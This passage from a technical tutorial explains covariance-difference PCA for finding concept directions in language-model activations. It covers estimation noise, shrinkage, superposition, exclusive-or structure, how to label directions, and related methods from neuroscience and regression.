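A direction with a real change in variance may fail to reappear in the second half because two eigenvalues are close together. Suppose the true difference is ΔΣ = diag(3, 2.9, 0), and sampling error adds 0.1 to the two off-diagonal entries for axes 1 and 2. The leading eigenvector then turns by 32 degrees towards axis 2. If the same error is added to the entries for axes 1 and 3 instead, the eigenvector turns by only 2 degrees.

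The two eigenvalues of about 3 are so similar that almost any direction in the plane of axes 1 and 2 has nearly the largest possible difference in variance, and a small error can change which direction has the largest estimated difference. Directions outside the plane have much smaller differences, so the same error barely changes the plane itself.

The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this precise. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a convenient version for any symmetric matrix, which therefore covers ΔΣ and its negative eigenvalues. If E is the estimated matrix minus the true one, and θ is the angle between an estimated eigenvector and the true one, then

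sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

Here ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E, and the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. In the example, ‖E‖ and the gap are both 0.1, so the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. For a subspace, only the gap between its eigenvalues and the rest matters. That gap is 2.9, so by their theorem the plane turns by less than 6 degrees.

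*Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes the gap as the strength of the signal and ‖E‖ as the size of the noise. When each set has 500 pure-noise activations of 4,096 numbers, ‖E‖ is about 14.3, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the gap exceeds 28.6. The bound covers the worst case, so an estimate can still be good when the gap is smaller. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derive a bound for smaller gaps.

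A researcher can plot the eigenvalues, cut the list at a large gap, and compare the subspaces from the two halves by their principal angles. If the subspaces agree but the individual directions do not, only the subspace is worth interpreting. A moderate cosine between the two halves' directions can understate how well each matches the true direction. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them will be only about 0.5. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

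Both halves can return the same direction even when the variance along it doesn't differ between A and B. If A and B both had a variance of 95 along axis 1, sampling error would still be largest there. In about a quarter of splits, both halves would show more variance in A by chance, and both could return axis 1 as the leading direction. Detecting this requires the held-out variances and their standard errors.

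### Drop the most extreme items

A single unusual text can also produce a direction whose variance appears to differ between the sets. In a set of 200 activations, an activation 20 units from the mean adds 20²/200 = 2 to the variance along its own direction. Removing massive activations beforehand eliminates the worst cases, but ordinary outliers remain.

One way to check for outliers is to project every activation onto the direction, remove the 1% of each set furthest from that set's mean, and fit again. Both sets need the same trimming, because it lowers the variance even when there are no outliers, by about 7.5% for Gaussian data. If the direction disappears, the next step is to read the texts that produced the removed activations. They may be formatting errors or the only texts in which a rare concept appears.

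### Shrinkage and prior reduction

Shrinkage stabilises a covariance estimate by pulling its eigenvalues towards a common value. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, as *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) sets it out, is a weighted sum of the sample covariance and the identity matrix. Writing s for the shrinkage strength and μ for the average variance over all coordinates, we can express it as

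(1 − s)Σ + sμI.

The estimator chooses s to minimise the expected squared error, so noisier samples get more shrinkage.

Shrinkage is of limited help in covariance-difference PCA, because adding a multiple of the identity matrix can't change an eigenvector. If both sets have the same shrinkage strength s, the directions and their order don't change. If s differs, the effect is the same as using a contrast weight of (1 − s_B)/(1 − s_A). In the four-axis example, shrinking A by 20% and B by 10% gives a weight of 1.125, which puts axis 2 first. Swapping the two strengths gives a weight of 0.89, which makes axis 1 look twice as important. Neither change is related to the concept, so a researcher who uses shrinkage here should use the same strength for both sets.

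Shrinkage helps far more when a method inverts a covariance matrix, as the ratio methods do. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts that uses inverted covariances of activations. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, HERALD's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 61.3 with the raw inverse and 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Adding a fixed constant to the diagonal instead gave a score of 86.0. When data were scarce, the fixed constant did better than Ledoit–Wolf, with 81.7 compared to 79.6.

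Shrinkage can hide a proportional change in a low-variance direction. *Compression Hacking* (2025) shows that Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage is biased when one eigenvalue dominates, because that eigenvalue also dominates the average towards which the others move. In the four-axis example, the average variance is 26.5 in A and 24.5 in B, almost all of it from axis 1. Shrinking both sets by 20% raises axis 2's variance from 4 to 8.5 in A and from 1 to 5.7 in B, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. Classical shrinkage also cannot correct a badly estimated eigenvector, since it changes only the eigenvalues. *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026) proposes a method that is not limited to changing eigenvalues, and it outperformed Ledoit–Wolf on brain scans with twice as many dimensions as samples.

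Reducing the number of dimensions before computing ΔΣ reduces the noise more directly. A researcher can subtract each set's own mean, run ordinary PCA on the pooled activations, keep the first k components and compute ΔΣ within them. With 500 activations per set, keeping 50 dimensions instead of 4,096 shrinks the range of noise eigenvalues from ±14.3 to ±0.92, if all variances are 1 and the components are computed from separate data. In simulations of PCA++, however, Wu and colleagues found that keeping too many components brought the noise back.

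The components should not be computed from A alone, because PCA would then favour directions in which A's variance is high partly by chance. This chance excess would produce positive eigenvalues in the comparison with B.

Even a fair choice of components can discard a direction whose variance differs between the sets. In the four-axis example, the variances averaged over the two sets are 95, 2.5, 1 and 3.5, so the first two pooled components are axes 1 and 4. Keeping only those two removes axis 2, the only direction with strong evidence of greater variance in A, and leaves axis 1 ranked first. The analysis is therefore worth repeating with several values of k.

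### Randomness in the solver

Directions can also vary between runs on identical data. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes such a fault in repeng, a library for making steering vectors. The library's training function let PCA choose its solver automatically, which selected a randomised algorithm for activations with more than 500 dimensions. The code did not fix the random seed, so the same inputs gave a different vector each time. For strong concepts the differences were too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine similarity between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. The fault is issue 78 on the project's GitHub page, and pull request 79 proposes fixing it by setting the solver to "full".

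repeng runs PCA on paired differences, not on ΔΣ, but any analysis with a randomised solver can have the same problem. A full eigendecomposition avoids it. For matrices too large for that, a fixed seed makes a result repeatable without making it accurate, so it is better to run the solver with several seeds and compare the directions before treating any disagreement between halves as sampling error.

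## What a direction of changed variance says about a concept

A direction can pass every test in the previous section without our knowing which concept, if any, it represents. Held-out variances can show that A varies more than B along the direction, but the direction itself is only a list of several thousand numbers. Connecting it to a concept requires an assumption about what activations are made of.

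### An activation as a sum of features

The usual assumption is that an activation is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the text, such as how favourable a review is. Feature i has a value f_i, which depends on the text, and a fixed direction d_i of length 1. The activation is

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

plus whatever the features leave out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, build their definitions on this sum. It assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which is true of some concepts but, according to Barez and colleagues, not of all.

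If the features are uncorrelated within each set, a set's covariance matrix is the sum of each feature's variance times d_i d_iᵀ. Subtracting gives

ΔΣ = c₁d₁d₁ᵀ + c₂d₂d₂ᵀ + …

where c_i is the variance of f_i in A minus its variance in B. A feature that varies equally in both sets drops out, however strong it is. So does the leftover part, if its covariance is the same in both. If only one feature changes, ΔΣ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the change, and the eigenvector is exactly that feature's direction. This is true even if thousands of unchanged features overlap with it.

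The formula does not depend on the average values of the features, so the directions it finds do not show how A differs from B on average. A positive eigenvalue means that A's items vary more than B's along the corresponding direction, and a negative one means that they vary less.

The names of the two sets can suggest the wrong label for a direction. Suppose A holds toxic comments from arguments about politics, sport and video games, and B holds polite comments from a cooking forum. The leading direction may well run from politics to video games. Someone who knew only that A was the toxic set might call it the toxicity direction, although both ends of it contain toxic comments. If the toxic comments were all about equally hostile and the polite ones ranged from warm to curt, hostility would vary less in A and could appear at the bottom of the list, with a negative eigenvalue. An on/off feature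 can even be more common in A and vary less there, as the next section shows.

If several features change at once, ΔΣ contains all of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a related method isolates one feature. In a language model's attention, a query vector from one token and a key vector from another determine how much the first token draws on the second. The method computes one query-key covariance matrix from keys that match the query on a chosen feature and another from keys that don't. The difference between the matrices isolates that feature if everything else is the same in both conditions. Covariance-difference PCA has the weaker requirement described earlier, that the other features vary equally in A and B.

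### When an eigenvector is not a feature

The eigenvectors of ΔΣ are perpendicular to each other, but a model's features need not be. If a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap. Shi and colleagues call this overlap superposition if some decoder can still read the features accurately.

Take two features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and suppose the variance of each is 4 higher in A than in B. Then

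ΔΣ = 4d₁d₁ᵀ + 4d₂d₂ᵀ,

and its eigenvalues are 4 × (1 + 0.6) = 6.4 along d₁ + d₂ and 4 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6 along d₁ − d₂. Neither eigenvector is a feature. The leading one lies 27 degrees from each of the two, and the second looks like a weak separate change that never took place.

| Change in variance | Angle between features | Eigenvalues | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 on d₁ only | Any | 4 | d₁ |
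| +4 on d₁, +4 on d₂ | 53° | 6.4 and 1.6 | d₁ + d₂ |
| +4 on d₁, −4 on d₂ | 53° | 3.2 and −3.2 | 18° from d₁, on the side away from d₂ |
| +4 on d₁, +2 on d₂ | 90° | 4 and 2 | d₁ |
| +4 on d₁, +4 on d₂ | 90° | 4 and 4 | Any direction in their plane |
| +4 on each of three features in a plane | 120° | 6 and 6 | Any direction in the plane |

The method recovers perpendicular features correctly if their changes differ in size. If the changes are equal, the eigenvalues are tied and the axes in the plane are arbitrary. The last row has three features spaced evenly in two dimensions, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues discuss. In that case, ΔΣ isn't enough to determine even how many features changed.

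The eigenvalue can also be misleading. In the case with a cosine of 0.6, even a researcher who knew d₁ and measured the difference in variance along it would get 4 + 0.36 × 4 = 5.44, because the measurement includes part of the change in the second feature.

In a small attention model with known features, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues found the same two problems. When the model had enough dimensions for every feature, their method recovered the subspace of a feature made up of several independent numbers, but the model had treated each number as a separate unit. When there were too few dimensions, the features overlapped and the method miscounted the dimensions of each. They conclude that their method finds features as the researcher defined them, which may not be the units the model uses. Several leading directions of ΔΣ are therefore safer to interpret together, as a subspace, than one at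 a time.

### The exclusive-or case

If features are correlated, each pair adds a further term to ΔΣ. It is the covariance of f_i and f_j in A minus their covariance in B, times

d_i d_jᵀ + d_j d_iᵀ.

This term can be the only difference between two sets. Suppose one feature is 1 if a review praises the acting and −1 if it pans the acting, and a second feature does the same for the plot. Every review in A praises both or pans both, and every review in B praises one and pans the other, so membership of B is the exclusive-or of the two kinds of praise.

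| | Reviews (acting, plot) | Mean | Variance of each feature | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Set B | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The two features are independent in the pooled reviews, and neither the means nor the variances of the features differ between the sets. With the two directions as perpendicular axes, ΔΣ is

| | |
|---|---|
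| 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 |

The covariance difference, A minus B, has eigenvalues of 2 along (1, 1) and −2 along (1, −1). Along (1, 1), A has a variance of 2 and B has none, while along (1, −1), B has a variance of 2 and A has none. Covariance-difference PCA detects this change, but the mean-difference vector cannot because it is zero.

A linear probe does little better. Its accuracy is at most 75%, because no straight line puts more than three of the four kinds of review on the correct side. But if we square each review's projection onto the first diagonal, every review in A scores 2 and every review in B scores 0.

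More generally, if two perpendicular features have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in both sets, and their correlation is r_A in A and r_B in B, the eigenvalues are ±(r_A − r_B)s₁s₂. Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign therefore suggest that a correlation has changed, but they don't prove it. A model could instead have one feature for overall quality, along the first diagonal, and another for the contrast between acting and plot, along the second. If the variance of the first rose by 2 and that of the second fell by 2, ΔΣ would be the same, so choosing between the two descriptions takes other evidence.

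### Whether language models contain such structure

The best-documented case involves truth and negation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation of a true or false statement as

x = μ + τt_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that kind on that topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, such as “The city of Paris is not in Australia.” The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P does so in affirmative statements but points from true to false in negated ones. The product τp is the exclusive-or of truth and negation.

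They fitted the model to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and scored each direction by its AUROC, which is 1 if the direction ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 at chance and 0 if the ranking is exactly reversed. The general direction t_G scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. On topics left out of the fit, t_P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA2 and Mistral families.

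Now let A be affirmative statements and B negated ones, with truth and falsehood equally common in each. A's activations vary along t_G + t_P and B's along t_G − t_P, so

ΔΣ = 2(t_G t_Pᵀ + t_P t_Gᵀ).

This is like the review example, with the two truth directions in place of acting and plot. If they are perpendicular, the leading variance-change direction lies halfway between them, and the difference in variance along t_G is zero. The mean-difference vector would reflect the presence of negation, not truth. If we instead compared true with false statements, with half of each set negated, the model implies that the means would differ by 2t_G. ΔΣ would not involve t_G, but would combine t_P with the vector between the average activations of affirmative and negated statements. These results are derived from the fitted model. Bürger and colleagues found their directions by regression on labelled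 statements and did not subtract covariances.

The effect should depend heavily on the layer, because the eigenvalues are ±2|t_G||t_P| and so both directions have to be strong. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured t_G and t_P in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers t_G dominated as t_P weakened. If the directions are perpendicular, the leading eigenvalue would be about 0.39 of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, and would shrink in later layers.

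A second case is Othello-GPT, a small model with the same design as a language model, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers could read the colour of the disc on each square only with non-linear probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Whether the disc is black depends on both that feature and whose turn it is, which is why reading its colour required a non-linear probe.

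| Probe on Othello-GPT | Best accuracy across layers |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

(Some of the 75% comes from empty squares, which are easier to identify, so it matches the 75% in the review example only by coincidence.) If there is also a direction for whose turn it is, then comparing positions with a black disc on some square to positions with a white disc there should produce the paired eigenvalues.

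Some language models may also represent exclusive-ors along their own directions. The blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes linear probes that could detect exclusive-ors in LLaMA-2-13B even when the combination had no obvious use, such as the exclusive-or of whether a statement began with “Alice” or “Bob” and whether it contained “not”. Two readers reported some contrary evidence in the comments. One ran a similar test on another model and got over 90% accuracy for each feature alone but at most 75% for their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one feature is present. The other reader found exclusive-or accuracy above 75% in Pythia-70m, a very small model, only in the last layer at one point in training.

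*Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network in which a linear probe can read an exclusive-or, but only with much larger weights than for a basic feature. This suggests that the exclusive-or has a direction with little variance. If a model stores the exclusive-or this way, the means of the two sets differ along that direction, and the mean-difference vector can find it. The case for needing covariances is therefore weaker in such a model, although the changed correlation between the two basic features still appears in ΔΣ.

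For simpler concepts, a linear probe seems to be enough. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compared linear and quadratic probes for singular and plural in three Pythia models. A quadratic probe also uses the products of pairs of coordinates, so it could exploit a changed correlation, but the linear probes were at least as accurate at every model size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that non-linear probes for word identity and inflection rarely extracted more than linear ones in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, though Turkish was an exception in several model families.

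These results show that a classifier doesn't need changed correlations for such concepts, but the correlations may still change. Such changes might go unnoticed because a full quadratic probe is hard to train. In the first study, training one took 44 minutes on activations of 512 numbers and required too much compute for the larger models. At 5,120 numbers, the probe would have over 13 million inputs, while computing ΔΣ at that size is routine.

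Ponde and colleagues measure covariance directly. Besides the pairs described earlier, they compared sentences on information security with sentences on the theory of computation. The difference in spread was 1.27 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.20 in BERT-large, and none of their roughly 1,000 shuffles produced a difference nearly as large. For hateful and non-hateful tweets, they attribute 93% to 94% of a measure of overall divergence to covariance. However, sampling noise alone would make the covariance part large, because they estimated covariances in 50 dimensions from 100 tweets per class. When they put a request to classify the tweet before each one, the difference in GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.42 to 0.39 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. It is unknown whether any of these differences has the exclusive-or form, because each score covers a whole matrix.

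### How to name a direction

To name a direction, the researcher projects the activations in both sets onto it, measuring from each set's own mean, and reads the twenty or so texts at each end of A and at each end of B. Both ends matter because a good label is a contrast, such as praise versus hostility. The texts from B serve as a check, because if the direction is a single feature that varies less in B, the extreme texts in B should show the same contrast in a milder form.

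In the exclusive-or example, A's extremes along the first diagonal would be reviews that praise both the acting and the plot and reviews that criticise both, which suggests the label “favourable against unfavourable”. B's reviews would all be at zero, so their order would be meaningless. Someone would notice that the sets differ in whether a review's opinions of the acting and the plot agree only if they also read the direction with the eigenvalue of −2, where B's reviews spread out and A's do not.

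Reading a direction's top sentences can suggest a label for it, but is very weak evidence that the label is right. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set had anything in common. The annotators didn't know whether a set held a direction's top sentences or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
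|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest projections on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT were as easy to name as neurons. They attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction include a few on the same subject. The labels also depended on the source of the texts. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs when the texts came from the website Quora, and descriptions of historical events with dates when they came from Wikipedia. Across four collections of text, the average neuron received about 2.5 different labels. It therefore helps to draw texts from more than one source, and to mix in lists from random directions without telling the person naming them which are which.

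The second step is to test the label on new texts. Someone who hasn't seen the projections rates each text for the proposed contrast, and the researcher checks whether the ratings predict the projections. The label also has to account for the difference in variance between the two sets. If the variance along a direction is 5 in A and 0.5 in B, and the ratings explain 4 of the variance in A and 0.4 in B, the label accounts for 3.6 of the difference of 4.5, or 80%. If a label predicts the projections well but explains equal amounts of variance in both sets, it describes the direction but doesn't explain why it ranked first.

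A direction's label should be tested on new texts that differ in kind from the original ones. Poulis and colleagues tested a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe would have passed a test on more statements of that form, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Even a label that passes a test on different texts may describe something only correlated with the real feature, and the test doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

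An intervention can test whether a direction's label is right. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations in one run, subtracts it in another, and compares the outputs. A step of one or two of set A's standard deviations along the direction keeps the activations within their normal range. If the label is right, the two interventions should push the output towards opposite ends of the contrast. If both only make the text worse, the result doesn't support the label.

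The comparison should be with random directions of equal variance. The variance along a random unit vector is on average the total variance divided by the number of dimensions, which is usually far less than the variance along a leading direction. A step of ordinary length for the leading direction would then be extreme along the random one, while a step of one standard deviation along the random one would be tiny. If the variances are equal, the steps match both in length and in standard deviations. One way to find such directions is to draw random mixtures of the pooled principal components, weighting each by its standard deviation, and keep those whose variance is within 10% of the target. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues made a looser comparison in their experiments on attention, using random subspaces with the same number of dimensions as the subspace under test.

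In experiments on Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for “mine” or “yours” to flip a disc in the network's representation of the board, then counted wrong predictions about which moves were legal on the altered board. The average fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, so the network uses the directions. But an earlier method, which altered activations using a non-linear probe for black and white, reduced the average to 0.12, so the success of the intervention didn't settle which description of the board was better.

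Researchers also disagree about how far to trust interventions of this kind. Makelov and colleagues, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), argue that an intervention along an arbitrary subspace can produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which they call an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations are illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how the experiments trained and evaluated the subspaces.

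Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims that people tend to conflate when they name a direction: that a decoder can read a feature's value from the activations, that the direction is the feature's own, and that the feature affects behaviour. Tests on new texts support the first and interventions support the third. The second can be false even when the other two are true. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, the leading direction d₁ + d₂ would correlate with ratings of either feature, and adding it to an activation would increase both. Testing the second claim requires texts in which the two features differ, such as reviews that praise the acting and criticise the plot, to see whether the projection follows one feature, the other or their sum.

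## When a concept shifts the mean and the method misses it

If a concept is present in every text of A and absent from every text of B, it varies within neither set, so covariance-difference PCA can miss it completely. In the four-axis example, the means of A and B are six standard deviations apart along axis 3, but the eigenvalue for that axis is 0.

### On/off features

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 10 to an activation when present and nothing when absent. If a share p of a set's texts contain the concept, the set's mean along that vector is 10p and its variance is 100p(1 − p), the same formula as for a mix of two topics. The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25 when p is 0.5.

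| Share of B with the concept | Share of A with the concept | Mean of A minus mean of B | Variance of A minus variance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | −16 |

Researchers usually try to build sets where every text in A has the concept and none in B does, for example with only harmful prompts in A and only harmless ones in B. This gives the largest possible difference in means and no difference in variance. Mislabelling a tenth of the texts in each set doesn't help, because both variances rise to 9 and cancel. The method finds the concept only when it varies more within one set than the other, as when half the comments in A are toxic and none in B are.

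If the concept is present in half of B and 90% of A, the eigenvalue is negative although the concept is more common in A. Someone who looked only at the positive end of the list would miss it. In general, the difference in variance is

100(p_A − p_B)(1 − p_A − p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the two shares. It is zero whenever the shares are equal or add up to 1.

Real concepts rarely shift every text's activations by the same amount. If the length of the added vector varied between texts with a standard deviation of 2, the contrast from 0 to 1 would have a variance difference of 4. That is small compared with a mean difference of 10, and an unrelated direction such as axis 1, with an eigenvalue of 10, would rank higher.

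Someone who wants to find a mean-level concept through variances should therefore mix texts with and without it in A and leave it out of B. If the concept is on/off, the mean difference m and the variance difference v along its direction give the share of texts in A that contain it, m²/(m² + v), and the size of the shift it causes, m + v/m. For example, m = 5 and v = 25 give a share of 0.5 and a size of 10.

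### What equal means rule out

In the opposite case, a concept changes the spread but leaves the means equal. The mean-difference vector is then zero, and most linear probes fail too. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues prove that if every class has the same mean, no affine predictor (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant. This holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

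By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For an affine predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean, so replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase the average loss. If the class means are equal, this replaces every activation with the same point, where the predictor has a single output. The predictor therefore does no better on the original activations than a constant.

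Conversely, if no affine predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, the multi-class form of logistic loss, then the class means are equal. With unlimited data, a linear probe trained with this loss can therefore beat a constant predictor exactly when δ is not zero.

The theorem concerns convex losses, so it does not apply to accuracy. Suppose that along some direction every activation in B is at 0, while nine tenths of those in A are at 1 and the rest are at −9. Both means are 0, so a probe trained with logistic loss would give every activation the same score. Yet a classifier that assigns everything above 0.5 to A and the rest to B is right 95% of the time. This difference between loss and accuracy also explains why a straight line could reach 75% in the exclusive-or case. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures ranking,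 and adds that non-linear predictors may still recover the label.

Equal overall means can also hide unequal means within subgroups. Using the method from *LEACE*, He and colleagues equalised the mean numerical representations of chest X-rays from patients with and without a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they could still tell from the representations who had a tube. A zero mean-difference vector is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent if the concept could affect some groups of texts differently from others.

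### Reading a difference in spread

If A and B have the same mean but A varies more, activations far from the mean on either side are more likely to come from A. The best rule along a single direction therefore uses the squared distance from the mean. For Gaussian sets of equal size with variances σ_A² and σ_B², the cutoff t satisfies

t² = ln(σ_A²/σ_B²) / (1/σ_B² − 1/σ_A²).

The table applies this to the four-axis example. Here y is an activation's coordinate, measured from the common mean except on axis 3, where it is measured from the midpoint of the two means.

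| Axis | Eigenvalue of ΔΣ | Best rule for assigning an activation to A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | \|y\| above 9.74 | 51% |
| 2 | 3 | \|y\| above 1.36 | 66% |
| 3 | 0 | y above 0 | 99.9% |
| 4 | −5 | \|y\| below 1.47 | 70% |

Classifying activations along the direction covariance-difference PCA ranks first barely beats guessing, while a direction with an eigenvalue of zero separates the sets almost perfectly. Even on axis 2, where the variance is four times as large in A, the best rule is wrong a third of the time, because most of A's activations lie in the range that B covers. A one-sided threshold on that axis would be right only 58% of the time.

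Squaring turns a difference in variance into a difference in means. The average of y² on axis 2 is 4 in A and 1 in B, so a linear probe that receives y² as an input can learn from that difference. If each set is centred on its own mean, the leading variance-change direction is the one along which the average squared readout differs most between the two sets.

Several weak differences in spread can add up to a strong signal. With ten independent directions like axis 2, the best rule adds up the ten squared coordinates and assigns an activation to A if the sum exceeds about 18.5. This rule is right 93% of the time. When there are many variance-change directions, it is therefore worth testing them together before concluding that spread is of little use for telling which set an activation belongs to.

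A more flexible probe can find such directions without a built-in squaring step. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive feature machines, which fit a non-linear predictor of a concept and calculate its gradient at each training activation. They then average the outer products of the gradients with themselves, use the resulting matrix to refit the predictor, and repeat this several times. The matrix's leading eigenvectors serve as concept directions. For the squared readout (v·x)², the gradient is 2(v·x)v. Its sign changes with the sign of v·x, so the gradients can average to zero. Their outer products, 4(v·x)²vvᵀ, cannot cancel, so the method recovers v.

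On four tests of hallucination detection in Llama-3.1-8B, using the best single layer, the gain over linear regression was modest.

| Benchmark | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| HaluEval, general | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| FAVA | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% |

Only the 3.4-point gain on the general questions was clearly larger than the variation between data splits. Linear regression can use only a difference in means, so for these concepts most of the information either probe can use seems to be in the means. The non-linear probe's small advantage may not come from variances, because it can also use other kinds of structure.

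### The same split in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long used both comparisons to work out what makes a neuron fire. They show an animal random stimuli, such as a flickering light, and collect the stimulus segments that came just before a spike. The average of these segments, called the spike-triggered average, is the mean-difference vector between the spike-producing stimuli and all stimuli if the stimuli as a whole average zero.

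Spike-triggered covariance compares the spreads by subtracting the covariance matrix of all stimuli from that of the spike-producing ones. In *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013) keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues, positive or negative, fall outside the range produced by random spike times. This is covariance-difference PCA, with random spike times in place of shuffled labels. When the stimuli are correlated, Aljadeff and colleagues then multiply the directions by the inverse of the stimulus covariance, as in the ratio method.

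Two hypothetical neurons show why both comparisons are necessary. Let s be the strength of the feature each neuron responds to. Across all stimuli, s has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Firing probability proportional to | Mean of s before a spike | Variance of s before a spike |
|---|---|---|
| s² | 0 | 3 |
| eˢ | 1 | 1 |

The squaring neuron responds equally to s and −s, so its spike-triggered average is zero, but it spikes more often at extreme values, which triples the variance. For the exponential neuron, multiplying the Gaussian density by eˢ gives a function proportional to exp(−s²/2 + s), which is a Gaussian with mean 1 and the same variance, so the covariance analysis finds nothing.

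Samengo and Gollisch (2012) discuss both cases in *Spike-triggered covariance*. A standard model of complex cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex, squares the outputs of two filters and adds them, so its spike-triggered average is exactly zero. Covariance analysis works well on real complex cells. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (2005) reports two significant directions in 17 of 26 complex cells recorded in cats. The two directions resembled striped patterns of similar orientation and spacing, a quarter of a cycle apart, much as the model predicts.

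For the exponential case, Samengo and Gollisch describe adding the spike-triggered average to the relevant directions. Some researchers remove the average's direction from every stimulus, run the covariance analysis on what remains, and then add that direction to the ones the analysis finds. The same procedure works for activations, with δ in place of the average.

Samengo and Gollisch also simulated a neuron with two relevant features. It fired most when the first was large and the second was far from zero in either direction. When they centred the spike-producing stimuli on their own mean, the second feature had the largest eigenvalue and the first had the smallest. When they measured from the other set's mean instead, which adds δδᵀ to the covariance difference, both features had eigenvalues above the baseline. Both analyses recovered both features, but the centred one found the first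 only because the spike-producing stimuli also had reduced variance along it. That feature's eigenvalue would have stayed at the baseline in the centred analysis if the neuron's response to it had been exponential.

A direction with very large variance can hide real changes here too. In natural images, the overall brightness of a patch varies far more than anything else, and Aljadeff and colleagues show that sampling error along this direction can mask the features a neuron responds to. Testing only the directions perpendicular to brightness for significance improved sensitivity by a factor of ten or more. Axis 1 masks axis 2 in a shuffling test in the same way.

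### The same split in regression

Statisticians have a similar pair of methods for finding which combinations of many variables x predict an outcome y. Both whiten x so that the pooled data have variance 1 in every direction, then slice the data by the value of y. Sliced inverse regression averages x within each slice and runs PCA on the averages. Sliced average variance estimation calculates the covariance matrix of x within each slice and looks for directions along which it differs from the identity matrix.

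If y = x², the slice around y = 4 contains values of x near 2 and near −2. The values in each slice average zero, so sliced inverse regression, which compares slice means, finds nothing. The variance within a slice, however, rises with y. Li and Zhu (2007), in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, note that sliced inverse regression fails in this way for symmetric relationships in general. They add that under certain conditions sliced average variance estimation finds every direction that sliced inverse regression does, and sometimes more.

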